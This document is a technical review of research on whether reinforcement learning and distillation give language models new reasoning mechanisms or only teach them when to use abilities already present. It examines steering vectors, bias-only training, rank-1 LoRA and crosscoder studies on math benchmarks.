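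One of the reasoning models is Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B (ORZ-7B), from a family made by applying RL directly to Qwen2.5 base models. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, the base model scores 71.5%, the hybrid 90.7% and the reasoning model 93.4%. The hybrid therefore recovers 19.2 of the 21.9 points separating the base model from the reasoning model, or about 88%.

The other two benchmarks, MATH500 and another 1,000 questions from the same collection, contain competition problems. The table lists all nine pairs and the average recovery for each type of training.

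| Reasoning model | Base model | Training | Average recovery for this type | Tokens steered, GSM8K / MATH500 | Most used category on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | RL | 76% | 7.1% / 5.9% | Algebraic manipulation |
| ORZ-1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | RL | 76% | 8.8% / 4.9% | Substitution and computation |
| ORZ-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | RL | 76% | 6.9% / 5.9% | Stepwise analysis |
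| ORZ-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | RL | 76% | 11.5% / 12.2% | Performing calculations |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Distillation | 8.5% | 15.8% / 12.0% | Metacognitive self-prompts |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Distillation | 8.5% | 17.6% / 12.5% | Restating the question |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | Distillation | 8.5% | 15.0% / 12.9% | Problem restatement |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Distillation | 8.5% | 23.3% / 23.4% | Evaluating expressions |
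| QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Both | About 21% | 28.6% / 22.7% | Arithmetic computation |

The hybrids for RL-trained models close about three quarters of the gap on average while steering 5 to 12% of tokens. On competition problems, the larger RL pairs recover only about 50 to 60% of the gap.

The paper's abstract reports an average recovery of 11% for distilled models. That figure matches the detailed results only if it includes QwQ-32B, which the paper elsewhere classifies as mixed because its training included both supervised fine-tuning and RL. The four purely distilled models average about 8.5%, so QwQ-32B's recovery must be about 5 × 11 − 4 × 8.5 = 21%. Moving it to the RL group would lower that group's average from 76% to about 65%, so average recovery is much higher for RL than for distillation however QwQ-32B is classified.

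Steering recovers essentially nothing in the Llama pair, the same pair in which Ward and colleagues found that the backtracking vector worked in the reasoning model but not in the base model. Two different methods have failed to make Llama-3.1-8B behave like its distilled version, which makes it less likely that the earlier failure came from a poor choice of layer or from counting the wrong words. The strength network's values for this pair were around 0.26, the lowest of the nine. This may be because no steering helped, although the effect of a given strength also depends on the length of the vectors.

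In the RL pairs, most steering goes to calculation, algebra, planning and stating answers, so the best evidence for the timing hypothesis concerns fairly ordinary mathematical steps. It is less clear whether the hypothesis holds for the behaviors that most visibly distinguish reasoning models, such as backtracking from a failed approach.

### Which parts of the hybrid matter

Venhoff and colleagues changed one part of the hybrid at a time:

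- When they chose the category at random, recovery was 20 to 28%.
- When they replaced the trained vectors with random ones, the hybrid did worse than the base model.
- When they steered at random positions, recovery was −8% in one test and 28% in another.

Random vectors fail, so an arbitrary disturbance is not enough to make the base model reason better. The other two results show that the choice of category and the timing both matter, as we would expect if the vectors produce distinct kinds of steps. But random categories still recover some of the benefit, so part of it is probably common to several vectors.

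Another control would be to train a single vector on all the positions where the two models disagree. If it worked as well as the full set, the hybrid would still depend on when steering is applied, but there would be little reason to treat the vectors as separate reasoning mechanisms. The 2025 version included a similar test, and the result fit poorly with that version's conclusion.

### From all reasoning models to RL-trained ones

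Venhoff and colleagues posted the first version on 8 October 2025 and revised it twice that month. In the first version, they made a broader claim, that "pre-training is when models acquire most of their reasoning mechanisms" and later training teaches the model to use them at the right time. Their evidence came from five pairs of base and reasoning models. Four of the reasoning models were distilled, and the fifth was QwQ-32B, which they described in that version as trained with RL.

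The headline result came from QwQ-32B on MATH500, where steering 12% of tokens recovered 91% of the gap between the base model and the reasoning model. The base model scored 63.4%, the hybrid 84.4% and the reasoning model 86.4%. On the same benchmark, the distilled Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters recovered 58% and 57% of the gap. The Llama pair recovered only 3.5% on MATH500 but 56% on GSM8K.

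Some of these percentages depended on very small gaps between the base and reasoning models. For the distilled 32B model on GSM8K, the paper reported 82% recovery, but the base model scored 92.6% and the reasoning model 94.8%. On 500 questions, that is a difference of 11 correct answers, of which the hybrid gained 9.

The 2025 hybrid also had two features that gave it extra help. One was a general "bias" vector that the researchers trained on whole reasoning traces and used alongside the category vectors. For QwQ-32B on MATH500, this vector alone raised accuracy from 63.4% to 76.8%, which is 13.4 of the 21 points that the full hybrid gained. Adding random categories or random vectors to it raised accuracy only to 77.8% and 77.2%, so choosing the right vector at the right time contributed about 7 points.

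At each steered token, the hybrid also tried several steering strengths and kept the resulting token to which the reasoning model assigned the highest probability. The reasoning model therefore helped determine which words were produced, as well as when steering was applied.

In the ICML version, the researchers train only the category vectors and the strength network, which sets the steering strength from the base model's own activations. They also switched to a bare question-and-answer prompt, so that any reasoning in the hybrid would come from steering rather than from the prompt. They added the four Open-Reasoner-Zero models, which let them compare RL with distillation.

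Under the new method, QwQ-32B's recovery fell from 91% on MATH500 to an average of about 21%, so results for the model pair behind the original headline claim no longer support it. Too much changed at once to identify the cause, but the selection step and the bias vector are plausible candidates.

An intermediate abstract by Venhoff and colleagues counted five RL-trained models and four distilled ones, so it still placed QwQ-32B in the RL group. The final abstract counts four of each and one mixed model. It also drops the general claim about reasoning models and applies the idea that training teaches "when" only to RL.

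One attempt to reproduce the 2025 method shows how sensitive it was. Nasvytis (2025), in *Reproducibility Report for ‘Base Models Know How to Reason’*, retrained the vectors for the smallest distilled Qwen model and tested the hybrid on 500 GSM8K questions. The hybrid scored 15 to 19 points below the base model, depending on how Nasvytis extracted the answers, compared with 3 points below in the original.

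Grading may explain part of the difference. The original code used GPT-4.1 as a judge by default, but Nasvytis could not afford this and extracted the final numbers automatically. A better extraction method raised the base model's score from 66.4% to 78.4%. That 12-point change is larger than the gap between the base and reasoning models in four of the five original GSM8K comparisons. For the ICML version, Venhoff and colleagues checked their automated judge against human grading and found close agreement (Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Grading errors are therefore unlikely to explain the large contrast in the newer results.

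### How much work the reasoning model does

The reasoning model is involved at every token, which makes "when" a much bigger contribution than it sounds. Suppose the base model writes that 7 × 8 is 54 and is about to use this result. The reasoning model may detect the error and therefore predict a different next token. That difference triggers steering, and the base model revises the calculation, but it relied on the reasoning model to find the mistake.

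Noticing that something is wrong is probably the harder part of backtracking and verification. A recovery of 76% shows that the base model can carry out much of the reasoning when a stronger model chooses what kind of step to take and when. It doesn't show that knowing when to take a step is simple, or that the base model already had that knowledge in some hidden form.

The other concern is that the vectors may work by selecting particular tokens, since the researchers trained them on the reasoning model's next tokens. One can test this by copying the tokens directly, without vectors. Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team did nearly this in *Sparse but Critical* (2026), though not to test the hybrid method. They let Qwen2.5-32B write an answer while an RL-trained version processed the same text. Wherever the two models' next-token probabilities differed by more than a set amount, they drew the next token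 from the RL-trained model.

On the 2024 problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the base model scored about 8% and one RL-trained version about 25%. Replacing fewer than 4% of the base model's tokens, about 38 per answer, with the RL-trained version's choices raised its accuracy to the RL-trained version's level. With a stronger RL-trained version, replacing 7.8% of tokens raised accuracy from 8% to over 44%. Conversely, replacing 5 to 10% of the tokens in the RL-trained models' answers with the base model's choices lowered their accuracy to about the base model's level.

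This supports the timing hypothesis in one respect. If the base model can write more than 90% of a successful solution, RL cannot have changed every part of how the model reasons. But it also suggests a simpler explanation for why hybrids work. Steering may succeed mainly because it produces the reasoning model's token at a few positions, since the share of tokens replaced (1.5 to 8%) is similar to the share that Venhoff and colleagues steer in RL pairs (5 to 12%).

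In the 2025 version, Venhoff and colleagues answered this kind of objection by arguing that 15 vectors contain too little information to pick out the right tokens across hundreds of different problems. This reply is weaker than it appears, because the base model already narrows the options. *Sparse but Critical* looked at positions where an RL-trained model and its base differ substantially. The RL-trained model's most likely token was also the base model's most likely token in about 30% of cases, and was among the base model's top three in over 80% or 90%, depending on the RL method. So when their most likely tokens differ, the RL-trained model's token ranks second or third in the base model at least 70 to 85% of the time.

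Choosing between two tokens takes one bit of information, and choosing one of 15 categories provides up to log₂ 15, or about 3.9 bits, which is enough in principle. But a fixed vector would still have to favor the right candidate in many different contexts, which is harder than copying a token, so the hybrid's success is some evidence of how the base model organizes its options. To find out how strong that evidence is, researchers would need to run both methods on the same pairs and check whether steering changes the following sentences in ways that a single copied token does not.

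### What the failure with distilled models means

Because their hybrids fail to reproduce distilled models, Venhoff and colleagues infer that distillation creates new mechanisms. They also cite the training loss of the steering vectors, which was much lower for RL-trained models than for the others. This means that the steered base models predicted the tokens of RL-trained models much better.

Venhoff and colleagues call these two findings independent, but both could have the same cause. RL keeps a model's text close to what its base would write, while distillation trains it partly on tokens the base would rarely write. Vectors therefore have to change the base model's output more to match a distilled model than an RL-trained one, whether the difference lies in the reasoning or in the style.

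*Sparse but Critical* reports the same contrast at the level of tokens. When the Qwen Pilot Team compared the base model with two RL-trained versions, the next-token probabilities were almost identical at over 83% of positions for one and over 98% for the other. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed many more positions, throughout the answer. The hybrids also steer more often in the distilled pairs, at 12 to 24% of tokens. A small set of fixed vectors may be too limited to reproduce so many changes. However, the 2025 hybrids, helped by the bias vector and the selection step, recovered more than half of the gap on MATH500 for two of the distilled models.

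Most of a hybrid's steering could go toward making the base model sound like DeepSeek-R1 without making it much better at mathematics. With the distilled 14B model, for example, 82% of the steered tokens on MATH500 fell into a category for restating the problem, and another 17% into one for metacognitive markers, phrases in which a model comments on its own thinking.

The two groups of models also differ in more than training method. All four RL-trained models come from one project and start from general Qwen2.5 models. The distilled models all learned from the same teacher, and they include a Llama model and a Qwen model specialized for mathematics. The fairest comparison is between ORZ-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which share a base model. Differences between these two can't come from the base model, but they could still come from training data, length of reasoning or writing style.

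The length limit may also have affected the groups unequally. The vectors were trained on only the first 2,048 tokens of each answer, so for a model that writes long answers, the training data may have excluded the late stages of a solution, where much of the checking takes place.

The evidence also comes from one subject. All three benchmarks are mathematical, and about half the training questions came from MATH, though some covered general reasoning and science. The reasoning models were told to work step by step and put the answer in a box, while the base model received a bare prompt, so some of the gap between them may reflect presentation rather than reasoning. The hybrid and base models received the same prompt, so comparing them is fair, but the hybrid could close part of the gap just by learning to write out its steps.

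### Whether RL teaches only timing

Even in the RL pairs, about a quarter of the gap remains, and for the larger models on competition problems, 40 to 50% remains. Better steering might close the rest, or RL might have taught the model something that steering can't supply. *Steepest Paths First* (Lin, Fang and Yan, 2026) tries to distinguish these possibilities by working with a model's weights instead of its activations.

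They looked for small changes to the weights that have an unusually large effect on what the model writes. To find them, they used the Fisher information matrix:

F = E[G Gᵀ]

G is the gradient of the log-probability of an answer with respect to the weights, and the average is over answers that the model itself writes. A step of size ε along a unit direction v changes the model's output probabilities by approximately ½ε² vᵀFv, measured as a KL divergence. The model's output is therefore most sensitive to steps along the directions with the largest vᵀFv. Finding these directions requires neither correct answers nor rewards.

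In Qwen3-0.6B, a shift along the most sensitive direction raised accuracy on held-out MATH problems by 13.8 percentage points and made answers 4.2 times as long. The researchers used an RL-trained checkpoint to choose the size of the shift, but not its direction. Shifts of the same size in random directions changed accuracy by only about 1 point. The model evidently could already reason at greater length, and a very simple change was enough to make it do so.

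They then trained the model with 40 steps of RL, which raised accuracy by 26.4 points, and split the resulting weight change into two parts. The part within the six most sensitive directions raised accuracy by 15.7 points alone, about 60% of the total gain. The remaining part raised it by 7.5 points alone and added 8.3 to 11.7 points when combined with the first. An equivalent part from training with shuffled rewards made the model worse, so the extra gain depended on rewarding correct answers.

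Unlike the model steered in the hybrid experiments, Qwen3-0.6B was not a base model. It had already learned to produce long reasoning, and the experiment suppressed this habit with a prompt that contained an empty thinking section. RL could therefore restore an existing habit, so the result is not directly comparable to the 76% recovery in the hybrid experiments, even though most of the gain in both cases appears to come from abilities the model already had.

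The balance shifted toward the rest of the weight change when less of the ability was hidden in this way. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, tested with a standard prompt, the sensitive directions added only 1.3 to 2.4 points, while the rest added 3.3 to 4.4. How much of RL's benefit counts as releasing old skills therefore depends on how well the prompt brought out those skills in the base model. This applies to the hybrids too, because their base models received a prompt that deliberately avoided encouraging reasoning.

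Lin and colleagues also gave models partial solutions containing errors. RL made the model better at recovering from them, and the full improvement required both parts of the weight change together. Of their measurements, this is the closest to backtracking and verification, and eliciting behavior the base model already had was not enough to produce the full improvement.

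## Training a few vectors instead of the whole model

The hybrids depend on a reasoning model at every token to decide when to steer. A simpler experiment leaves that model out. Researchers freeze the base model, add one trainable vector to the residual stream after each layer, and run RL on those vectors alone:

h′_ℓ = h_ℓ + s_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the activation after layer ℓ and s_ℓ is that layer's vector. Once training ends, the model receives the same vectors for every problem and at every token. The researchers then compare its accuracy with that of a copy in which training could change every weight.

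A constant vector can't look up a fact, do arithmetic or detect an error, because it doesn't depend on the input. One vector for each of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers, with 4,096 numbers per vector, adds up to 131,072 numbers, about 0.0016% of the model's size. If these vectors recover most of the gain from RL, nearly all the computation that produces the better answers must come from weights that training didn't change.

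### How much of the gain returns

In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment on four models. An answer earned a reward only if it was correct and appeared in a required box. For comparison, they trained LoRA adapters, which add a small correction to the model's weight matrices. Unlike a constant vector, a LoRA correction depends on the input.

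The table shows accuracy in percent when training and test problems came from the same dataset. The last column gives the vectors' gap recovery, with full RL training as the target.

| Model | Dataset | Before training | Full RL training | Vectors only | LoRA | Gap recovery, vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 0.6 | 78.9 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 29.3 | 86.5 | 79.9 | 85.4 | 88% |
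| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 1.1 | 76.5 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | 66.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 1.5 | 44.5 | 51.4 | 53.7 | 116% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 28.7 | 70.4 | 65.3 | 69.4 | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 0.8 | 27.4 | 22.1 | 24.3 | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH | 32.5 | 52.4 | 50.8 | 50.4 | 92% |

The vectors recover at least 80% of the gap in every case, and in one case they beat full training. Sinii and colleagues think that changing fewer parameters may have prevented overfitting. They tried only a narrow range of training settings, so some of the full training runs may have performed worse than they could have.

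Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 0.6% to 74% on grade-school problems with only 43,008 added numbers. Training so few numbers is unlikely to produce that much new ability, so the model could probably already solve many of the problems but didn't put its answers in the box. If so, much of the gain in rows with such low starting scores is a change of format, as hypothesis (d) predicts. The Llama Instruct model is more informative because it already answered 66% of the GSM8K problems correctly before training. The vectors raised its score by 21 points, as much as full training did.

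The vectors also generalize fairly well. Vectors trained on GSM8K raised Qwen2.5-1.5B to 48.7% on the much harder MATH problems, close to the 51.4% it reached with vectors trained on MATH itself.

The paper concludes that the reasoning skills already exist in the base model. But this conclusion relies on a "working assumption" that a vector can only amplify features the network already contains, which is close to the claim being tested. The abstract of the published version describes the results as an upper limit on how many parameters must be trained for this kind of reasoning, and that conclusion doesn't depend on the assumption.

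### A single word explains much of one vector's effect

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, examines what the vectors do. The group trained vectors for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and averaged accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks. Qwen scored 14.3% before training, 43.8% after full RL training and 42.9% with a vector at every layer.

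Those scores come from drawing each token at random according to the model's probabilities. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, the untrained Qwen model scored 24.8% and the fully trained one 46.0%, so RL's gain falls from 29.5 points to 21. For Llama, it falls from 14.7 points to 6.9. So a good part of RL's gain in these models, perhaps half of it in Llama, came from stopping them from choosing unlikely tokens, which doesn't require a new reasoning direction.

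The group also trained vectors one layer at a time. The best single vectors, in the middle layers of Qwen, reached about 40%, achieving 87% of the gain from full training. A vector at the last layer reached 29.4%, achieving about half of the gain.

The last-layer vector is the easiest to understand because no later layer can process it. Leaving aside a normalization step, the unembedding matrix W turns the steered activation into

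W(h + s) = Wh + Ws

The term Ws is the same at every position, so the vector gives each token in the vocabulary a fixed bonus or penalty. This matters mostly at positions where the token was already a plausible choice. For example, a bonus of 2 multiplies a token's odds by e², or about 7.4, which raises a probability of 20% to about 65% but a probability of 0.01% to only 0.07%.

In Qwen, the favored token was "To", and nearly all of the change occurred at the first word of the answer. To check that this word mattered, the researchers removed the vector and added "To" to the end of each prompt. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. "To" probably helps because it tends to begin a sentence such as "To solve this problem, we first…", which leads the model to work in steps.

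Llama's last-layer vector favored "Step" in the same position, but its effect was weaker. With greedy decoding, adding "Step" to the prompt worked better than the vector, perhaps because the vector keeps acting after the first word, when it no longer helps. Vectors trained on a different dataset again favored "To" and "Step".

Vectors at earlier layers do more than this. In Qwen, the vector one layer earlier also made words about process more likely, such as "calculations" in place of "solution", along with tokens that begin Python comments. It hardly changed the attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens the model draws information from. Most of its effect came through the layer's MLP, the part that processes each position separately. The middle-layer vectors work best but are the hardest to trace, and it is still unclear what they do inside the model.

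Both papers measure accuracy, but neither counts how often the steered models revise a step or check a result. The specific effects they identify are on openings, vocabulary and code. The results are therefore better evidence of how RL affects mathematics scores than of how it affects backtracking, such as saying "Wait".

### Moving trained vectors between sibling models

The same paper moved its vectors between related models of the same size: a general base model, its instruction-tuned version and a version specialized for mathematics. It expresses the result as

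relative gain = (score with the other model's vectors − score with none) / (score with its own vectors − score with none)

A value of 1 means the borrowed vectors work as well as the model's own, and a negative value means they do harm.

| Model receiving the vectors | Vectors from base | Vectors from instruct | Vectors from math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | (own) | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.94 | (own) | 0.31 |
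| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.36 | 0.21 | (own) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | (own) | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.55 | (own) | −0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.32 | 0.05 | (own) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | (own) | 0.28 | not available |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.74 | (own) | not available |

Most borrowed vectors help somewhat, which Sinii and colleagues take as a sign that fine-tuning largely preserves the useful directions. In raw scores, the lowest value, −0.34, is a drop of one point, from 35.8% to 34.8%, in a model whose own vectors added only three points. The highest, 0.94, is a rise from 13.4% to 23.2%.

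The Llama result depends on the prompt. In the table, the instruct model received the base model's prompt template, which suited it badly. It scored 3.3% without vectors and 17.0% with the base model's vectors. With the template from the main experiments, it scored 11.8% without vectors, 11.7% with the base model's vectors, and 26.1% with its own. The relative gain fell from 0.74 to about zero. In this pair at least, the base model's vectors may have been correcting a mismatch between model and prompt.

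The table shows whether a direction survives instruction tuning or extra mathematical training. It doesn't directly show what survives reasoning training, because none of these models is a reasoning model trained from another in the group.

### Copying an RL-trained model with vectors

In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) first trained a model with RL. They then froze the original model and trained vectors to make it imitate the RL-trained one. They used one constant vector for each of the 16 layers they controlled, for a total of 40,960 numbers in Qwen3-4B.

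The vectors recovered over 85% of the RL gain on most tasks. The tasks covered mathematics, science, code and following instructions, a wider range than in the other vector experiments. However, the starting models were distilled R1 models and Qwen3 models with thinking mode switched off. All of them had already learned from reasoning text, so the experiment measures what further RL adds to such models.

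The vectors did much worse with teachers not produced by RL, and some runs collapsed. The hybrid experiments showed a similar split between RL-trained and distilled models, but these results suggest a more exact explanation, since each successful teacher began as a copy of its student. Imitation can't be the obstacle, because the vectors also learned from the RL-trained teachers by imitation, and did about as well when the teacher wrote the text as when the student did.

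Cai and colleagues therefore attribute the difference to the distance between teacher and student. At small distances, full training, LoRA and constant vectors performed about equally. At larger distances, full training did best, followed by LoRA and then the vectors. Some of the text in this comparison came from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, whose own training included RL, so text from an RL-trained teacher is not necessarily easy to copy with a few vectors.

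Depth mattered as well. Constant vectors worked in the early and middle layers but not near the output, where LoRA and full training of a single layer still did. To find out why, the team let the strength of the late vectors vary from token to token:

h′ = h + b σ(a · h)

The vector b is still a fixed direction. The vector a is applied to the current activation, and the function σ turns the result into a strength for b, mostly between 0 and 1. Making the strength depend on the input improved results at all four late layers tested, while adding the same number of parameters without this dependence did not. In late layers, the learned strengths gathered near 0 and 1, so the model was in effect switching b on and off.

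The late vectors also look most like reasoning. Under the logit lens, the words they promote most include "Wait", "But", "perhaps" and "Alternatively", while the more effective vectors from earlier layers promote a jumble of word fragments. Adding a constant vector that promotes "Wait" helps little because most of the time there is nothing to reconsider. When a constant vector is added earlier in the network, the remaining layers can turn it into different effects in different contexts. This fits the result from the distilled Llama model, where the best backtracking vector came from layer 10 and did not promote "wait" directly.

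### Whether there is one right vector

Cai and colleagues tested whether a trained vector that recovers most of the gain is the only direction that RL uses. After training one vector per layer, they trained a second set with each vector orthogonal to the first vector at its layer, then a third set orthogonal to both, and so on. They evaluated each set without the others.

On a science benchmark, the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 67.5% with the first set and 62.0% with the eighth. The researchers call this drop modest and infer that the first direction is the strongest but far from the only one that works.

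The strength of this evidence depends on the model's score without steering. If that score were 40%, the eighth set would produce 80% of the first set's gain (22 of 27.5 points). If it were 60%, the eighth set would produce only 27% of the gain (2 of 7.5 points).

One control gives some reason to think the later vectors contribute to the improvement. When the team confined the vectors to the 30% of directions along which the model's activations vary most, training produced no meaningful improvement. So training doesn't find a good substitute in just any part of the space.

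*Small Vectors, Big Effects* seems to contradict this result. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Sinii and colleagues trained orthogonal vectors at layers 14 and 15. None matched the original, and accuracy fell with each additional one. But performance also fell with each additional set in the newer study by Cai and colleagues, particularly in smaller models, so the two studies' measurements are closer than their conclusions. Sinii and colleagues also steered one layer at a time and trained with rewards, whereas Cai and colleagues steered 16 layers together and trained the vectors so that the model's probabilities matched a teacher's. With 16 layers, vectors at other layers can compensate for a weaker one.

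Both studies are consistent with there being one best direction and several poorer alternatives, so a vector that works may not be the one that training used.

### Why distilled text needs more than a constant vector

RL and supervised training differ even more when the update is tiny. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) shrank LoRA to just 13 trainable numbers. Training them with RL was enough for a Qwen2.5 model with about 8 billion parameters to reach 91% on GSM8K. Supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to perform as well.

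A likely reason is that RL can use all of a small update's capacity to raise accuracy, while supervised training uses much of it to match the teacher's phrasing and layout.

The theory in the paper by Cai and colleagues makes the limit of constant vectors more exact. Let Δ(x) be the change in activation that would make the student match its teacher in context x. The best constant vector is the average of these changes, μ. If every direction matters equally, the share of the required change that it can supply is

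ρ = |μ|² / E[|Δ(x)|²]

Suppose there are two equally common contexts and activations have one dimension. If the required changes are 3 and 1, their average is 2, and ρ = 4 / 5 = 80%. If they are 3 and −1, their average is 1, and ρ = 1 / 5 = 20%. The average squared change is the same in both cases, but in the second the changes partly cancel. The formula holds only for small changes, and ρ measures a share of the change in activations, not accuracy. Still, the example shows how a constant vector can do well with one teacher and badly with another that is no better at mathematics.

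An update that depends on the input can avoid the cancellation. The smallest ordinary LoRA has rank 1, which means that it changes a weight matrix W to W + baᵀ. For an input x, the output becomes

Wx + b(a · x)

The dot product a · x measures how far the input x lies along the vector a, and the update adds b multiplied by that value. In the second case above, if a · x is 3 in one context and −1 in the other, setting b = 1 produces exactly the change needed in each.

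In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained a rank-1 LoRA for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 and compared it with full fine-tuning on the same traces.

| Benchmark | Before training | Rank-1 LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Gap recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
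| GPQA Diamond (science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

On AIME, the gap between the LoRA and full fine-tuning is only three problems out of 30, so the 73% is the least certain of these figures.

The LoRA has less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model, but it does much more than a set of steering vectors. It adapts seven matrices in each layer, 448 in all, so at every token it takes 448 measurements and makes 448 corresponding changes. Some of the measurements have a recognizable meaning. One is active on the word "Wait", and an SAE trained on all 448 learned a feature for "Hmm" and similar signs of hesitation.

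The parts of the LoRA attached to the MLPs matter most. Without them, the model did worse than the original model on one of the three benchmarks. Without the parts attached to attention, it did worse than with the full LoRA but still better than the original model.

A rank-1 update is a natural way to implement the repurposing hypothesis. If the network already computes a signal such as doubt, vector a can detect it and vector b can connect it to a new response. The study doesn't establish that this happened. Steering with the LoRA's directions gave inconclusive results. The model's behavior didn't change noticeably until the steering was more than 50 times the normal size, and then the model tended to backtrack. A better test would run the original model on the same text and check whether the quantities the LoRA measures already track the places where a reasoning model changes course.

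This success also isn't directly comparable to the hybrids' poor results for distilled models. Those models learned from 800,000 examples, while the target model here learned from 1,000. The researchers expect larger datasets to produce circuits that their smaller dataset did not. The starting model here was also already instruction-tuned.

Llama-3.1-8B allows a somewhat closer comparison because it has been the starting point for both distillation and RL. Steering recovered essentially none of the gap to its distilled version, but constant vectors recovered 80 to 92% of the gap to its RL-trained version. The RL gap was an easier target, since the model started from scores near zero and learned to answer in the right format. Even so, the two training methods gave opposite results on the same base model, so the difference between Qwen and Llama can't fully explain the contrast.

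### Whether a small update can install something new

However, a small update can have a large effect. Changing one character in a program can make it do something it has never done before. The 13 numbers in the study by Morris and colleagues hold 16 bits each, or 208 bits in total. That is far too little to describe a method for solving problems, but plenty to select an unusual way of using the model's other 8 billion parameters.

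As a hypothetical example, suppose a model backtracks, abandoning its current step, whenever an internal signal of doubt rises above 3. The signal is 2.5 at flawed steps and 0.5 at sound ones, so the model never backtracks. Adding a constant vector that increases the signal by 1 raises these values to 3.5 and 1.5, so the model now backtracks at all the flawed steps and only those.

In one sense the vector has installed a new behavior, since the original model never backtracked. But the original model already detected flawed steps and responded to strong doubt, so training only had to supply the number 1. I think the results for constant vectors are best read the same way, as good evidence that the later layers of the original model can already turn some push into better answers. This counts against the new-direction and repurposing hypotheses for the gains that RL produced in these experiments,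 because both say that training had to change how the later layers respond.

The example also complicates the claim that RL teaches a model when to reason. A constant vector can recover most of RL's gain even though it contains no information about timing, so any timing in the steered model must come from the frozen weights. In the hybrids, steering at random positions destroyed most of the benefit, but each of those vectors represented one kind of step, such as a calculation, and would be disruptive in the wrong place. Vectors trained to be active all the time can make the model more responsive to cues it already detects. RL may therefore need to teach less about timing than the hybrid results suggest.

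It is less clear whether the vectors amplify signals the original model uses. Cai and colleagues ranked directions by how much the frozen model's activations vary along them. The top 10% of directions contained only 1 to 2% of the trained vectors' squared length, compared with about 10% expected for a random vector. The vectors therefore push activations mainly in directions where they ordinarily vary very little. Earlier layers may never have written a meaningful signal in those directions, in which case RL found a new way to control the model. The signal could also be rare. A direction that is active at one token in a hundred adds little to the overall variance, and signals of doubt strong enough to make a base model change course would be about that rare.

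The objection is stronger for distillation. A rank-1 LoRA has few parameters, but it adds 448 connections between the model's internal signals and its behavior. If one of them links an existing signal of doubt to the word "Wait", the model has gained a connection that its original weights lacked.

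## Comparing internal features before and after training

A trained vector shows what a frozen model can be made to do, but not what reasoning training changed inside the model. To find those changes, researchers split the activations or computations of both models into many small parts, called features, and look for features that only the reasoning model has. Early studies of distilled models found apparently new features for self-correction and checking. Later work showed that the usual method labels many features as new when the base model already has them.

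### What a new feature is

The sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in the hybrid experiments had at most 15 features, while most SAEs have tens of thousands. An SAE is usually trained on one model's activations, so it can't show whether reasoning training created a feature or the base model already had it.

A crosscoder learns one set of features from two models at once. Each feature j has a single activation f_j, computed from both models' activations at the same token, and a separate decoder vector for each model:

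base activation ≈ sum of f_j d_j(base) + constant

reasoning activation ≈ sum of f_j d_j(reasoning) + constant

If d_j(base) has almost no length, the feature plays almost no part in reconstructing the base model's activations, and researchers label it specific to the reasoning model. A common score compares the lengths of the two vectors:

Δ = ½ (1 + (|d(reasoning)| − |d(base)|) / (the larger of the two lengths))

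Equal lengths give 0.5. Lengths of 1 and 0.2 give 0.9, the usual threshold for calling a feature new.

A transcoder adapter describes how training changes a model's MLPs. Each of its features corresponds to a kind of input that the MLP responds to differently after training. That input may be a signal the base model already had.

These definitions match the two senses in which a model can "have" a direction. Crosscoders and SAEs describe what earlier layers have written into the residual stream, while adapters describe how the MLPs respond to it. A crosscoder could therefore find no new features even if the MLPs had learned a completely new response to a signal that was already in the base model.

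### Features that only distilled models seemed to have

In *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, Baek and Tegmark (2025) trained crosscoders on DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, each paired with its base model. Each crosscoder had 32,768 features and covered the layer halfway through the network. The training text was half reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and half general text.

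Most features had decoder vectors of similar length in both models. GPT-4o-mini labeled the 100 features most specific to the distilled model, including features for self-reflection and verification. A typical passage for the self-reflection feature contains a calculation of the coordinates of a point in a triangle, followed by "Wait, let".

To test whether such features matter, Baek and Tegmark chose features that often fire on words like "Wait", "Therefore" and "Alternatively" and have longer decoder vectors in the distilled model than in the base model. They set these features to zero and measured the change in the logits of those words. The logits fell in the distilled model but barely changed in the base model.

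This contrast is partly a result of how the features were selected. Setting a feature to zero removes f_j d_j from each model. The chosen features had longer vectors in the distilled model, so removing them disturbed that model more.

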